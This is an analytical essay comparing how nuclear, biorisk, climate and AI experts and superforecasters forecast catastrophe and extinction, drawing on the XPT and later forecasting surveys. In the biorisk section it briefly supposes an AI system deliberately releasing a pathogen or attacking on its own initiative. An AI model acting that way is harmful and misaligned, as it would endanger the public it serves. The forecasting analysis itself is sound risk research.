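The date may have mattered too. The XPT began four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and ended in autumn 2022. That autumn, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence saw a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops at Kherson. Forecasters may have been calmer by 2024, but the American public was not. The share of Americans who thought a nuclear war within ten years was at least fairly likely rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024, though the two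 figures come from different pollsters.

Another possibility is that forecasters respond too little to the size of the disaster. Someone who thinks "a nuclear war is very unlikely" may write down about 1% whether the question is about 10 million deaths or 800 million. Seeing both questions side by side would have exposed the problem, but nobody in either study saw them that way.

The mismatch makes the ratio of 5 less reliable. If half of all nuclear wars that kill 10 million people went on to kill a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters of 2022 would have given about 2.6% for the 2024 question. The ratio would then have been 1.9, almost the same as in the XPT. The one-half figure is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how much the ratio depends on which superforecasters answered and when. In both studies, nuclear experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters, and for disasters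 short of extinction the ratio is somewhere between two and five.

The 2024 survey also found a gap between experts and superforecasters, even though its experts came mostly through professional nuclear networks and spent about a working day on it, rather than the months the XPT took. The gap therefore does not depend on the unusual people who joined the XPT. Selection could still play a part, since the specialists least interested in catastrophe may have ignored the invitation. These experts were also not asked about AI or pandemics, so we don't know whether they would have been more worried than superforecasters about those risks too.

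### How people judged escalation in a crisis

The gap did not appear in a pilot study with a different design. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three one-day workshops that the foreign-policy think tank held in 2024 on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each workshop had twelve to fourteen participants, including nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters, and 36 people took part in total. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

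Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate from each level to the next. The levels above the starting point were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, nuclear use by the US, and a nuclear strike on a US state. Participants could also add routes that skipped levels. They discussed how escalation might happen but didn't share their estimates, so that they wouldn't copy one another.

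Multiplying the chances along a route gives the chance of reaching the top. If each of the five steps has a 10% chance, the result is one in 100,000, and at 1% each it is one in ten billion. Disagreements at each step therefore compound. For one of the China crises, the participants' estimates of a strike on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the wait for such a strike would be about eleven seconds by one person's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

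They also disagreed about how a crisis would escalate. Most participants' estimates implied that they were fairly sure, with an average probability of 70% to 75% for the path they thought most likely, but in every crisis they favoured at least five different paths. They agreed more about what would follow the first use of a nuclear weapon. In about two thirds of cases, their estimates implied that the war was more likely to stop there than to escalate to each further level.

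The Carnegie Endowment found no relationship between a person's area of expertise and their estimates of escalation. This is an exception to the pattern, and it concerns the stage after fighting begins, where the 2024 survey suggests much of the disagreement lies. But the workshops could easily have missed a gap. Answers from 36 people that span many orders of magnitude cannot reveal a fivefold difference. The organisers had also looked for specialists with a range of views about escalation, which would make any difference between specialists and forecasters harder to detect. Some participants were new to conditional probabilities and struggled with them throughout.

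The lack of a deadline may also have hidden a gap between the two groups. Participants estimated the risk of escalation over the whole crisis, however long it lasted. Nuclear experts generally expected events to move fast, and some said a one-year limit would have made little difference to their estimates. The forecasters mostly expected a slower crisis and indicated that they would have given lower estimates under such a limit.

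## How far apart were they on pandemics and biological weapons?

In the XPT, the biorisk experts, who specialise in biological dangers, put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1%. The superforecasters put it at 0.01%, a hundred times lower. On extinction from nuclear war, the gap ratio was 7.4. Yet the biorisk experts thought a catastrophe from a natural pathogen slightly less likely than the superforecasters did. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these medians for 2100:

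| By 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Gap ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Extinction, engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 |
| Catastrophe, natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Extinction, natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 | 0.008 |

"Natural" here means only that nobody has genetically engineered the pathogen. An ordinary virus that leaked from a laboratory would count.

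Participants answered these four questions in surveys at the beginning and end of the tournament, without discussing them. They gave numbers but no reasons because the Forecasting Research Institute was worried about information hazards, since a written explanation of how a virus could kill everyone might give a terrorist ideas. Unlike the nuclear and AI medians, these medians don't come from people who had argued about the exact questions for months.

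The figures come from the final survey, which 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed. With seven forecasts, the median is the fourth highest, so each expert figure in the table is one person's answer. A single expert could have removed the reversal on natural catastrophe by answering slightly differently. The hundredfold gap is harder to dismiss, because at least four of the seven experts answered 1% or more, while at least half of the superforecasters answered 0.01% or less.

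Fourteen biorisk experts completed the first survey. Eight were graduate students. Six worked on health security and one worked on synthetic biology, the field closest to engineering viruses. The institute had found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk and a post on a forum for effective altruists. It expected them to be more worried about extinction than, say, attendees of a global health security conference.

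The gap on extinction from engineered pathogens grew during the tournament, while the gap on AI extinction narrowed. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens fell by about a factor of ten and the experts' rose slightly. Williams found the same changes among people who completed both surveys, so dropouts did not cause them.

Both groups also cut their estimates of extinction from natural pathogens by about a factor of ten, so the experts were willing to revise downwards and to use very small numbers. In the end, the experts rated extinction from engineered pathogens a hundred times as likely as extinction from natural ones, while the superforecasters rated it less than six times as likely. General pessimism about disease would not produce that pattern, so the experts seem to have been worried about engineering in particular.

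The biorisk experts also seem to have expected an engineered catastrophe to be much more lethal than the superforecasters did. Their median for extinction was a third of their median for catastrophe, while the superforecasters' was one eightieth. For nuclear war, the fractions were about 1/15 for the nuclear experts and 1/54 for the superforecasters. The biorisk experts' 1% median for extinction is nearly twice the nuclear experts' 0.55%. This doesn't fit Williams's claim that every group considered biological risk less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear war, though the claim is true of the superforecasters.

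For natural and engineered pathogens combined, the experts' estimates of the chance of extinction come to 1.01% and the superforecasters' to 0.012%. Earlier estimates for roughly similar outcomes vary even more. Toby Ord gave 3.3% for an existential catastrophe by 2120, and Pamlin and Armstrong in 2015 gave 0.01% for an "infinite impact" by 2115. In 2021, the forecasting website Metaculus gave 0.17% for a fall of more than 95% in the world's population by 2100. That is about a sixth of the experts' figure and fourteen times the superforecasters', though for an event less extreme than extinction. Neither group looks clearly unusual compared with these earlier estimates.

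The size of the gap can matter for policy. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of death from new biotechnology 20 times as high as the superforecasters' do, and an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high. He was asking whether society should try to speed up science, given that faster progress would also bring dangerous techniques sooner. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that it shouldn't if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more to reach the same conclusion with the superforecasters' figures.

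### Pandemics that kill more than 1% of people

Participants discussed a milder outcome, a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within five years. The probabilities are higher than those for a catastrophe, as expected, because this outcome also includes the worst pandemics.

| Pathogen killing over 1% | By | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
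| Engineered | 2030 | 1.22% | 0.25% | 4.9 |
| Engineered | 2050 | 8% | 1.5% | 5.3 |
| Engineered | 2100 | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Natural | 2030 | 1% | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| Natural | 2050 | 5% | 1.69% | 3.0 |
| Natural | 2100 | 8.14% | 3.63% | 2.2 |

The two groups' disagreement about engineered pathogens was almost entirely about the years before 2050. Between 2050 and 2100, the experts' median rises by 2.25 percentage points and the superforecasters' by 2.5. If the risk is spread evenly over the years in each period, the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of about 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, compared with 0.06% for the superforecasters. After 2050, both imply about 0.05%. Subtracting medians like this is rough, but the experts appear to have expected a few dangerous decades followed by lower risk, while the superforecasters expected a low and fairly steady risk. The ratio between the groups'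 forecasts was 2.6 for 2100, but twice as large for the next few decades.

The experts thought a natural pathogen was more than twice as likely to kill over 1% of people as the superforecasters did, but slightly less likely to kill over 10%. The experts' medians imply that about one in ten pandemics that kill over 1% would kill over 10%, while the superforecasters' medians imply more than one in four. The experts may have had a good reason for this, but only seven of them answered the 10% question and nobody discussed it, so the mismatch may just reflect which experts were still participating at the end.

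Several teams calculated that if epidemics continued at their historical rate, there would be a 20% to 24% chance of a natural pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Experts and superforecasters both gave much lower estimates, mostly because of modern medicine, and the superforecasters' estimate was the lower of the two.

### Laboratory escapes and biological attacks

The XPT also asked about ways in which people might cause an epidemic. Here the experts were not consistently more worried.

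| Median forecast up to 2050 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 people | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Non-state attacks killing over 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| State attacks killing over 1,000 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Non-state attacks killing over 100,000 | 0 | 0.038 |
| State attacks killing over 100,000 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Countries with a suspected bioweapons programme | 10.5 | 7 |

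The figures for laboratory escapes are expected numbers of events, because the origin of an outbreak may never be certain. Under the question's rules, an outbreak that a panel considers 30% likely to have come from a laboratory counts as 0.3 of an escape. The experts expected fewer escapes than the superforecasters, and fewer attacks that kill more than 100,000 people. They expected more attacks that kill over 1,000, although the only suspected case by a state in the twentieth century is Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War, and there is no suspected case by a non-state group.

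Biorisk experts also expected more countries to have biological weapons programmes than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were not higher for every country. Forecasters predicted what share of an expert panel would agree that each country had a programme at some time between 2022 and 2050. The median forecast for Russia was 95% among biorisk experts and 80% among superforecasters, but for the United States it was 8.5% among biorisk experts and 30% among superforecasters.

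The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill some 80 million people by 2050, and such a pathogen would presumably have to come from an attack or an accident. If it came from an attack, an 8% chance would mean at least 0.08 expected attacks that kill over 100,000 people, but their median forecast was zero. If they instead thought nearly all the danger came from accidents, they must have expected far worse accidents than the superforecasters did, because they forecast fewer deadly escapes but gave five times the odds of an engineered pandemic.

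Williams suggests two reasons. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen on purpose. The XPT defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation without official ties to a government, so an AI acting alone might not count as one.

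If the experts did have AI in mind, part of the biological gap is a disagreement about AI and is little evidence of a general cause. But this doesn't easily explain the forecasts for natural pathogens. The experts predicted fewer Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (the World Health Organization's formal declarations about dangerous outbreaks) than the superforecasters did, but they gave more than twice the odds of a natural pandemic that kills over 1% of people.

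The reversals on particular routes may also come from how people interpreted the questions. When asked how many large attacks there will be, someone who sees an 8% chance of one might write zero, because that is the most likely number, while someone else with the same belief would write 0.08. Eleven of the fourteen biological questions were also optional, so some had very few expert answers. For both reasons, the reversals are weaker evidence than the gap on engineered pandemics, where the experts' median was higher at all three dates.

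### AI and human-caused epidemics

In a later study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters directly how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of such an epidemic in 2028, first as things stood and then assuming that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, had reached various levels of skill in biology.

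These experts were a different kind of group from the XPT's experts. They included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a consortium for engineering biology, and think tank researchers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

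| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove most of the added risk.

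The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', both for the baseline and for the rise in response to AI. If the superforecasters had been lower by the same factor as in their XPT forecast of an engineered pandemic by 2050, their baseline would have been about 0.06%, too far below the experts' 0.3% to be called similar. The two groups also had similar expectations about AI. Most participants thought that models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Matching the virologists was the condition that raised the experts' estimate to 1.5%.

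This makes it less likely that the XPT experts were more worried than superforecasters about engineered pandemics because they expected AI to help terrorists more. If that were the reason, experts should have raised their estimates further when told to assume a highly capable model, but they did not, or not by much. The study doesn't test whether the XPT experts were worried about an AI that attacks on its own initiative.

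The lower threshold may explain why the gap was so much smaller than in the XPT. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is several hundred times smaller than one that kills 1% of humanity. In the XPT, the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' for engineered pathogens rose from 2.6 at 1% of humanity to 3.8 at 10% and 100 at extinction. At 100,000 deaths, the experts expected fewer attacks than the superforecasters did. The two groups could therefore roughly agree at that level in 2025 and still differ widely on extinction.

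But the experts of 2025 may also have been less worried than the XPT's experts. A steady risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 8% over the 28 years from 2022 to 2050, the same figure the XPT's biorisk experts gave for a much worse and narrower event, an engineered pathogen killing some 80 million people. The experts of 2025 may have expected the annual risk to rise after 2028, which would bring their total for 2050 above 8%, but they still seem less worried. This fits the explanation that the XPT attracted biologists with an unusual interest in extinction.

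Other forecasts of human-caused epidemics show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the annual deaths from epidemics that a lone attacker might start. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and the two groups' median estimates were similar, though every reviewer was very uncertain.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate of all 77 was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after a laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no significant benefit. When participants imagined a future trial in which AI made novices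 five times as successful, their median roughly doubled, to 0.7%. Estimates rose with the assumed benefit from AI in all three groups, so here too the superforecasters accepted that more capable models would increase the risk.

The middle half of the first forecasts in that survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. If opinions in the earlier study varied as much, the medians of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters could have been close partly by luck. In samples of that size, a twofold or threefold difference between the groups could easily go unnoticed, but a hundredfold difference could not.

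## Is there a comparable gap on climate change and natural disasters?

The XPT did not ask how likely climate change was to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, so there is no gap ratio for climate. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the risks it did ask about: AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens, non-anthropogenic causes (those not caused by humans) and all causes together. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the participants' individual forecasts, covers four extinction questions, none about climate. The claim that experts worry more than superforecasters about climate change therefore has much weaker support than the same claim about nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The tournament did ask about natural disasters, and the two groups gave similar odds that these would cause extinction.

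Participants may still have had climate change in mind when they forecast a catastrophe from any cause. The superforecasters' median for any cause was about 9%, while their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 8%. That difference is weak evidence that they were counting climate change, because the medians for separate causes need not sum to the median for any cause. The same subtraction for extinction leaves 0.53%, which is more than the superforecasters gave to AI. They are unlikely to have thought that unnamed dangers were worse than AI, so the remainder is probably a result of adding medians.

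### Forecasts of climate technology

The XPT's climate questions were about measurable quantities, such as the global temperature and the share of electricity from solar and wind power. Two of the questions were about technology in 2024, one on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the other on direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide (CO2) from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the forecasts on these two questions with what happened.

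| In 2024 | Climate experts | Superforecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO2 captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic, and the climate experts were more so than the superforecasters. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of climate experts used to calculate these medians. Some other questions in the tournament had one to four experts, so the difference could come from a few people.

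Even if the difference is real, it is weak evidence of how dangerous the experts thought climate change was. If they had been right about direct air capture, the machines would have removed the equivalent of less than 0.002% of the 36.7 billion tonnes of CO2 the world emitted in 2019. Someone could expect the industry to grow that fast and still expect terrible damage from warming. The damage also depends on how strongly the climate responds to emissions and how well societies cope, and we can't infer anyone's views on either from their forecast of hydrogen prices.

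Faster technical progress also has opposite effects on the two risks. Cheap hydrogen would make climate change less dangerous, while people who fear AI mostly fear what more capable systems could do. The AI experts expected faster progress on AI than the superforecasters did, just as the climate experts expected faster progress on hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps specialists tend to expect faster progress in the technologies they follow. That would raise their estimates of AI risk but lower their estimates of climate risk, without any difference in how fearful they are. However, two climate questions are weak evidence for this tendency, and it would not explain the gap on nuclear war.

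Seth Wynes and colleagues surveyed 211 climate experts, who were pessimistic about warming but optimistic about technology. According to Solar Daily, 86% of the experts expected global temperatures to rise more than 2°C by 2100, with a median forecast of 2.7°C. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, where one of the researchers works, reports that the median respondent also thought carbon removal could reach up to five billion tonnes a year by 2050. That is 500,000 times what direct air capture removed in 2024, although carbon removal includes other methods, such as planting trees.

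### Superforecasters on extinction from climate change

Superforecasters answered a question about climate change and extinction in a separate project by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's original forecasting team. The project ended two months before the XPT did. Its report, *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), presents 1,377 forecasts by 51 superforecasters on 22 questions. Ten subject experts commented on the first round of forecasts, and the superforecasters could then revise them. The project did not collect forecasts from the experts, so it cannot show a gap between the two groups either.

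The superforecasters put the chance that climate change would be a cause of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2300. The 1% is not comparable with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, because Good Judgment combined individual forecasts into a "consensus" figure, while the XPT figure is a median. For 2100, one forecast was 10% and the rest were between 0% and 1%, with a median of 0.00055%, or about one in 180,000. For 2300, 21 of the 26 forecasts were at or below 1%, with a median of 0.05%, while one person answered 55%, which would add about two percentage points to a simple average of all 26.

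The question was also broader than the XPT's questions about single risks. Climate change only had to be a necessary cause of extinction. If drought led to a war that would not otherwise have happened, and the war killed everyone, climate change would count. One superforecaster worked through the possibilities by estimating the chance of extinction from each danger by 2100, and the share of those cases in which climate change would be necessary:

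| Danger | Chance of extinction | Share needing climate change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Unknown dangers | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| Total | | | 0.048% |

This climate forecast consists entirely of forecasts about other dangers. A climate scientist who used the same method but held the XPT experts' views on AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics would reach a higher total, even if they agreed completely with the forecaster about the climate. A gap on a question like this would therefore partly repeat the gaps on other risks, and it would be a mistake to count it as a separate case.

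The superforecasters gave low numbers because they trusted humans to adapt. They reasoned that people already live in very different climates, that some regions would stay habitable, and that even a disaster that killed most of humanity would probably leave survivors. Optimism about emissions had little to do with it. Fewer than a third of them thought climate policy would help curb emissions by 2050, and many expected poorer countries to go on burning cheap coal and oil and governments to put other needs first. One thought 3°C of warming was the most likely outcome, close to the climate experts' median of 2.7°C, though the project did not ask everyone for a temperature.

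Some superforecasters described ways they could be wrong. Ecosystems might collapse one after another, faster than people could adapt. Melting permafrost could release enough greenhouse gas to push warming far beyond current projections. They also worried that scarcity would lead to wars with nuclear or biological weapons, or that a weakened society would fail to recover from some other disaster.

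A shorter summary, also titled *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change*, reports that almost all the superforecasters considered catastrophic effects quite possible, and that they saw a chance of billions of deaths. This counts somewhat against the idea that superforecasters dismiss every large disaster. But the summary gives no probability, and "quite possible" could mean 2% or 40%.

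Even if the XPT had included a question on climate catastrophe, its five-year limit would have left out much of the harm. Heat, failed harvests and displacement could kill a billion people over fifty years without meeting the threshold. A climate scientist who expected this could still give a very low probability of catastrophe. It would be fairer to ask climate scientists and superforecasters to forecast total deaths over several decades at a stated level of warming, so that disagreements about emissions did not affect their answers.

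### Natural disasters

The XPT's questions about natural disasters excluded pathogens. Hadshar gives these medians for the superforecasters:

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| Extinction | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

If we divide each extinction figure by the number of years it covers, the annual chance is about one in two million every time. That is what we would expect from people who multiplied a historical rate by the length of the period. In their AI forecasts, by contrast, nearly all the extinction risk falls after 2050.

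The combined data support Karger's remark that the two groups nearly agreed on natural extinction. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the median across all participants is 0.005% by 2100, excluding forecasts of exactly zero. The two groups were about equal in size, so the combined median should be roughly the geometric mean of theirs. That would put the experts' median at about 0.006%, or roughly 1.4 times the superforecasters'. The same method gives the experts about 5% for extinction from any cause, close to their actual median of 6%. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of a natural existential catastrophe, a somewhat broader outcome, at 0.01% over roughly a century, only about twice the superforecasters' figure.

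This near-agreement counts against any explanation in which one group inflates or shrinks every estimate by the same factor. If the experts were simply several times more fearful than the superforecasters, their estimates of asteroid risk should have been several times higher too. The near-agreement is less of a problem for the specialist explanation, which it would contradict only if the experts included many asteroid or volcano specialists.

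The long geological record is an obvious reason for the agreement, but individual forecasts of natural extinction by 2100 still ranged from about one in 6.6 million at the 5th percentile to one in 100 at the 95th, a ratio of about 66,000. The corresponding ratio for nuclear extinction was about 5,800. Participants therefore disagreed more about natural extinction than about nuclear extinction, despite the better record, but the disagreement was not between experts and superforecasters.

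Humanity's long survival should have ruled out some of those answers. A 1% chance by 2100 means that a natural disaster wipes out humanity, or nearly does, about once every 7,800 years, yet humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years. People who gave 1% may have thought modern societies far more fragile than earlier ones, or may just have meant "almost impossible". Nine participants, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. The risk from an asteroid impact can't be zero, so these answers suggest that a few superforecasters also round very small risks down to nothing.

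In the forecasts that Williams reports, experts and superforecasters gave similarly close estimates for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, but not for extinction from one or for a natural pandemic that kills over 1% of people. So the gap doesn't always disappear when a risk has a natural origin. Forecasters can estimate the rate of outbreaks from past epidemics, but to estimate the chance of extinction they also have to judge how far a disease could spread and whether isolated groups would survive, which they can't determine from past epidemics.

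## Is the gap on AI larger than the others?

Experts and superforecasters differ by more percentage points on AI than on any other risk, for both catastrophe and extinction. Measured as a ratio, the gap on AI is the largest only for catastrophe. For extinction, the AI ratio is almost the same as the nuclear ratio and far below the ratio for engineered pathogens.

| Risk, by 2100 | Catastrophe: gap ratio | Catastrophe: points | Extinction: gap ratio | Extinction: points | Experts answering |
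|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 29 or 30 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 | 2.2 | 100 | 0.99 | 7 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 0.48 | 13 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85 | −0.15 | 5.6 | 0.008 | 7 |

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it wrote that the groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest on nuclear war. In the table, however, they are closest on natural pathogens. The institute's description does fit the pathogen questions that participants debated, which were about a pathogen killing more than 1% of people. On those questions, the gaps were 6.3 points for engineered pathogens and 4.5 for natural ones, compared with 4 for nuclear catastrophe. But this compares pandemics that kill 80 million people with nuclear wars that kill 800 million.

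### When to use points and when to use ratios

Percentage points suit policy questions because expected harm depends on absolute probability. A catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, so each point of disagreement amounts to at least 8 million expected deaths (deaths multiplied by their probability). The two groups' medians for catastrophe differ by about 79 million expected deaths on AI, 32 million on nuclear war and 18 million on engineered pathogens.

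Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and then 100 new researchers, among the risks. The institute also asked participants to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. In the final survey, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second, which matches their forecast that a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI one. The institute suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, even though they thought it deserved less money overall than nuclear weapons.

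Ratios are better than percentage-point differences for detecting a shared habit of judgement. A forecaster who halves every estimate of disaster will turn 8% into 4% and 0.02% into 0.01%, a drop of four points in one case and a hundredth of a point in the other. The habit could not be to subtract four points from every estimate, because most forecasts of extinction would then be negative.

### Subtracting the nuclear gap from the AI gap

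Suppose the experts' estimates exceed the superforecasters' by a general factor *g* on every risk, and by a further factor *a* on AI alone. The gap ratio on AI is then *g* × *a*. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln(AI ratio) = ln *g* + ln *a*

The general factor's share of the AI gap is therefore ln *g* divided by ln(AI ratio). If the whole nuclear gap is general, *g* is simply the nuclear ratio:

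- Catastrophe: ln 2 / ln 5.6 = 0.69 / 1.73 = 40%
- Extinction: ln 7.4 / ln 7.9 = 2.01 / 2.07 = 97%

The factor left over for AI alone is 2.8 on catastrophe and 1.06 on extinction. Taken literally, these factors mean that more than half of the disagreement about an AI catastrophe needs an AI-specific explanation, but almost none of the disagreement about AI extinction does. It is hard to think of a cause that would affect one so much more than the other. More likely, part of the nuclear gap on extinction comes from the dispute over nuclear winter rather than from a general difference between the groups. If so, 97% is too high an estimate of how much of the AI extinction gap is general.

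The same subtraction in percentage points gives 41% for catastrophe, about the same as before, but only 18% for extinction.

The result also depends on which risk supplies the general factor. Nuclear war is one choice among several:

| Source of the general factor | Gap ratio | Share of the AI gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | | |
| Nuclear weapons, XPT | 2.0 | 40% |
| Nuclear weapons, 2024 survey (10 million deaths by 2045) | 5.0 | 93% |
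| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 | 76% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85 | −9% |
| **Extinction** | | |
| Nuclear weapons | 7.4 | 97% |
| Natural pathogens | 5.6 | 83% |
| Engineered pathogens | 100 | 223% |
| Natural disasters (rough estimate) | 1.4 | 16% |

A share above 100% would mean that something about AI brings the two groups closer together, and a negative share would mean that experts are generally less worried than superforecasters. Neither is believable, and the spread of answers shows that the method's main assumption, that a single general factor applies to every risk, is false. The 40% and 97% figures illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

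The result depends nearly as much on which nuclear study is used as on which risk is compared. With the ratio of 5 from the survey by Williams and colleagues, the general factor would account for almost all of the AI gap on catastrophe. However, that survey used a lower death toll and an earlier date, so its ratio isn't directly comparable with the one it would replace.

### Earlier deadlines

For extinction by 2100, the ratio of experts' estimates to superforecasters' is nearly the same for AI and nuclear war, but for earlier dates it is much larger for AI.

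| By | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35 | 2.0 | 200 | 20 |
| 2050 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 37 | 12 |
| 2100 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

The ratio of 200 is unreliable because it compares two tiny probabilities, one in 5,000 and one in a million. The figures for 2050 are better evidence. The AI experts gave a 1.1% chance of extinction by then, and the superforecasters gave 0.03%. With the nuclear ratio for the same date, the share of the AI gap on extinction attributed to experts' generally higher risk estimates falls from 97% to 69%.

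A later deadline may shrink the AI gap further. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later project with concerned experts and sceptics, the two groups' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by more than a hundredfold. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous may therefore be about when the harm would happen. By contrast, the ratio between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of nuclear catastrophe hardly changes with the deadline.

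### Comparing events of similar probability

The ratio of experts' estimates to superforecasters' tends to grow as events become less likely, and for all four risks it is higher for extinction than for catastrophe. If superforecasters tend to set small probabilities especially low, comparing the ratios by type of disaster is unfair, because AI extinction is fairly likely compared with the other extinction events. A fairer comparison uses events that superforecasters considered about equally likely.

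Among events that superforecasters considered similarly likely, the gap ratio (experts' estimate divided by superforecasters') was about two to four times as large for AI as for the other risks. For events by 2100 to which superforecasters gave between 2% and 4%, the ratio was 5.6 for an AI catastrophe, compared with 2 for a nuclear catastrophe, 2.2 for a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of people, and 2.6 for an engineered pathogen doing so. For events they gave between 0.3% and 0.8%, the ratio was 6.8 for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 7.9 for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 2 for a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 and 3.8 for an engineered-pathogen catastrophe by 2100.

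For risks that superforecasters put at around 0.01%, it is less clear whether the gap on AI is larger. Experts' estimates were 12 times superforecasters' for nuclear extinction by 2050, 35 times for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 100 times for extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100.

This comparison mixes deadlines and death tolls, and several of the ratios come from the same few experts, so it is weaker evidence than the number of figures might lead a reader to think. But it counts against treating the near-tie between AI and nuclear war on extinction as the main result. A forecasting habit that depends on how unlikely an event seems could explain why extinction ratios are large across risks, but not why the ratio for AI is larger than for other events that seemed just as unlikely.

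### How much could be chance?

The rankings are based on very small groups of experts. A standard method gives a 95% confidence interval for a median using only the ranked answers. For the 88 superforecasters, the interval runs from the 35th lowest forecast to the 54th, and for 30 AI experts, from the 10th to the 21st. For 13 nuclear experts, it runs from the third lowest to the third highest. With seven biorisk experts, it has to run from the lowest answer to the highest.

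The width of those intervals in percentages depends on how closely the answers cluster. In the published 95% intervals for extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper bound was about twice the lower bound for superforecasters, three times for domain and non-domain experts, and five times for the roughly 15 general x-risk experts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found these intervals surprisingly narrow, given how widely individuals disagreed. Another replied that extreme answers hardly affect a median's interval, and that forecasters like round numbers, so many answers fall near the middle.

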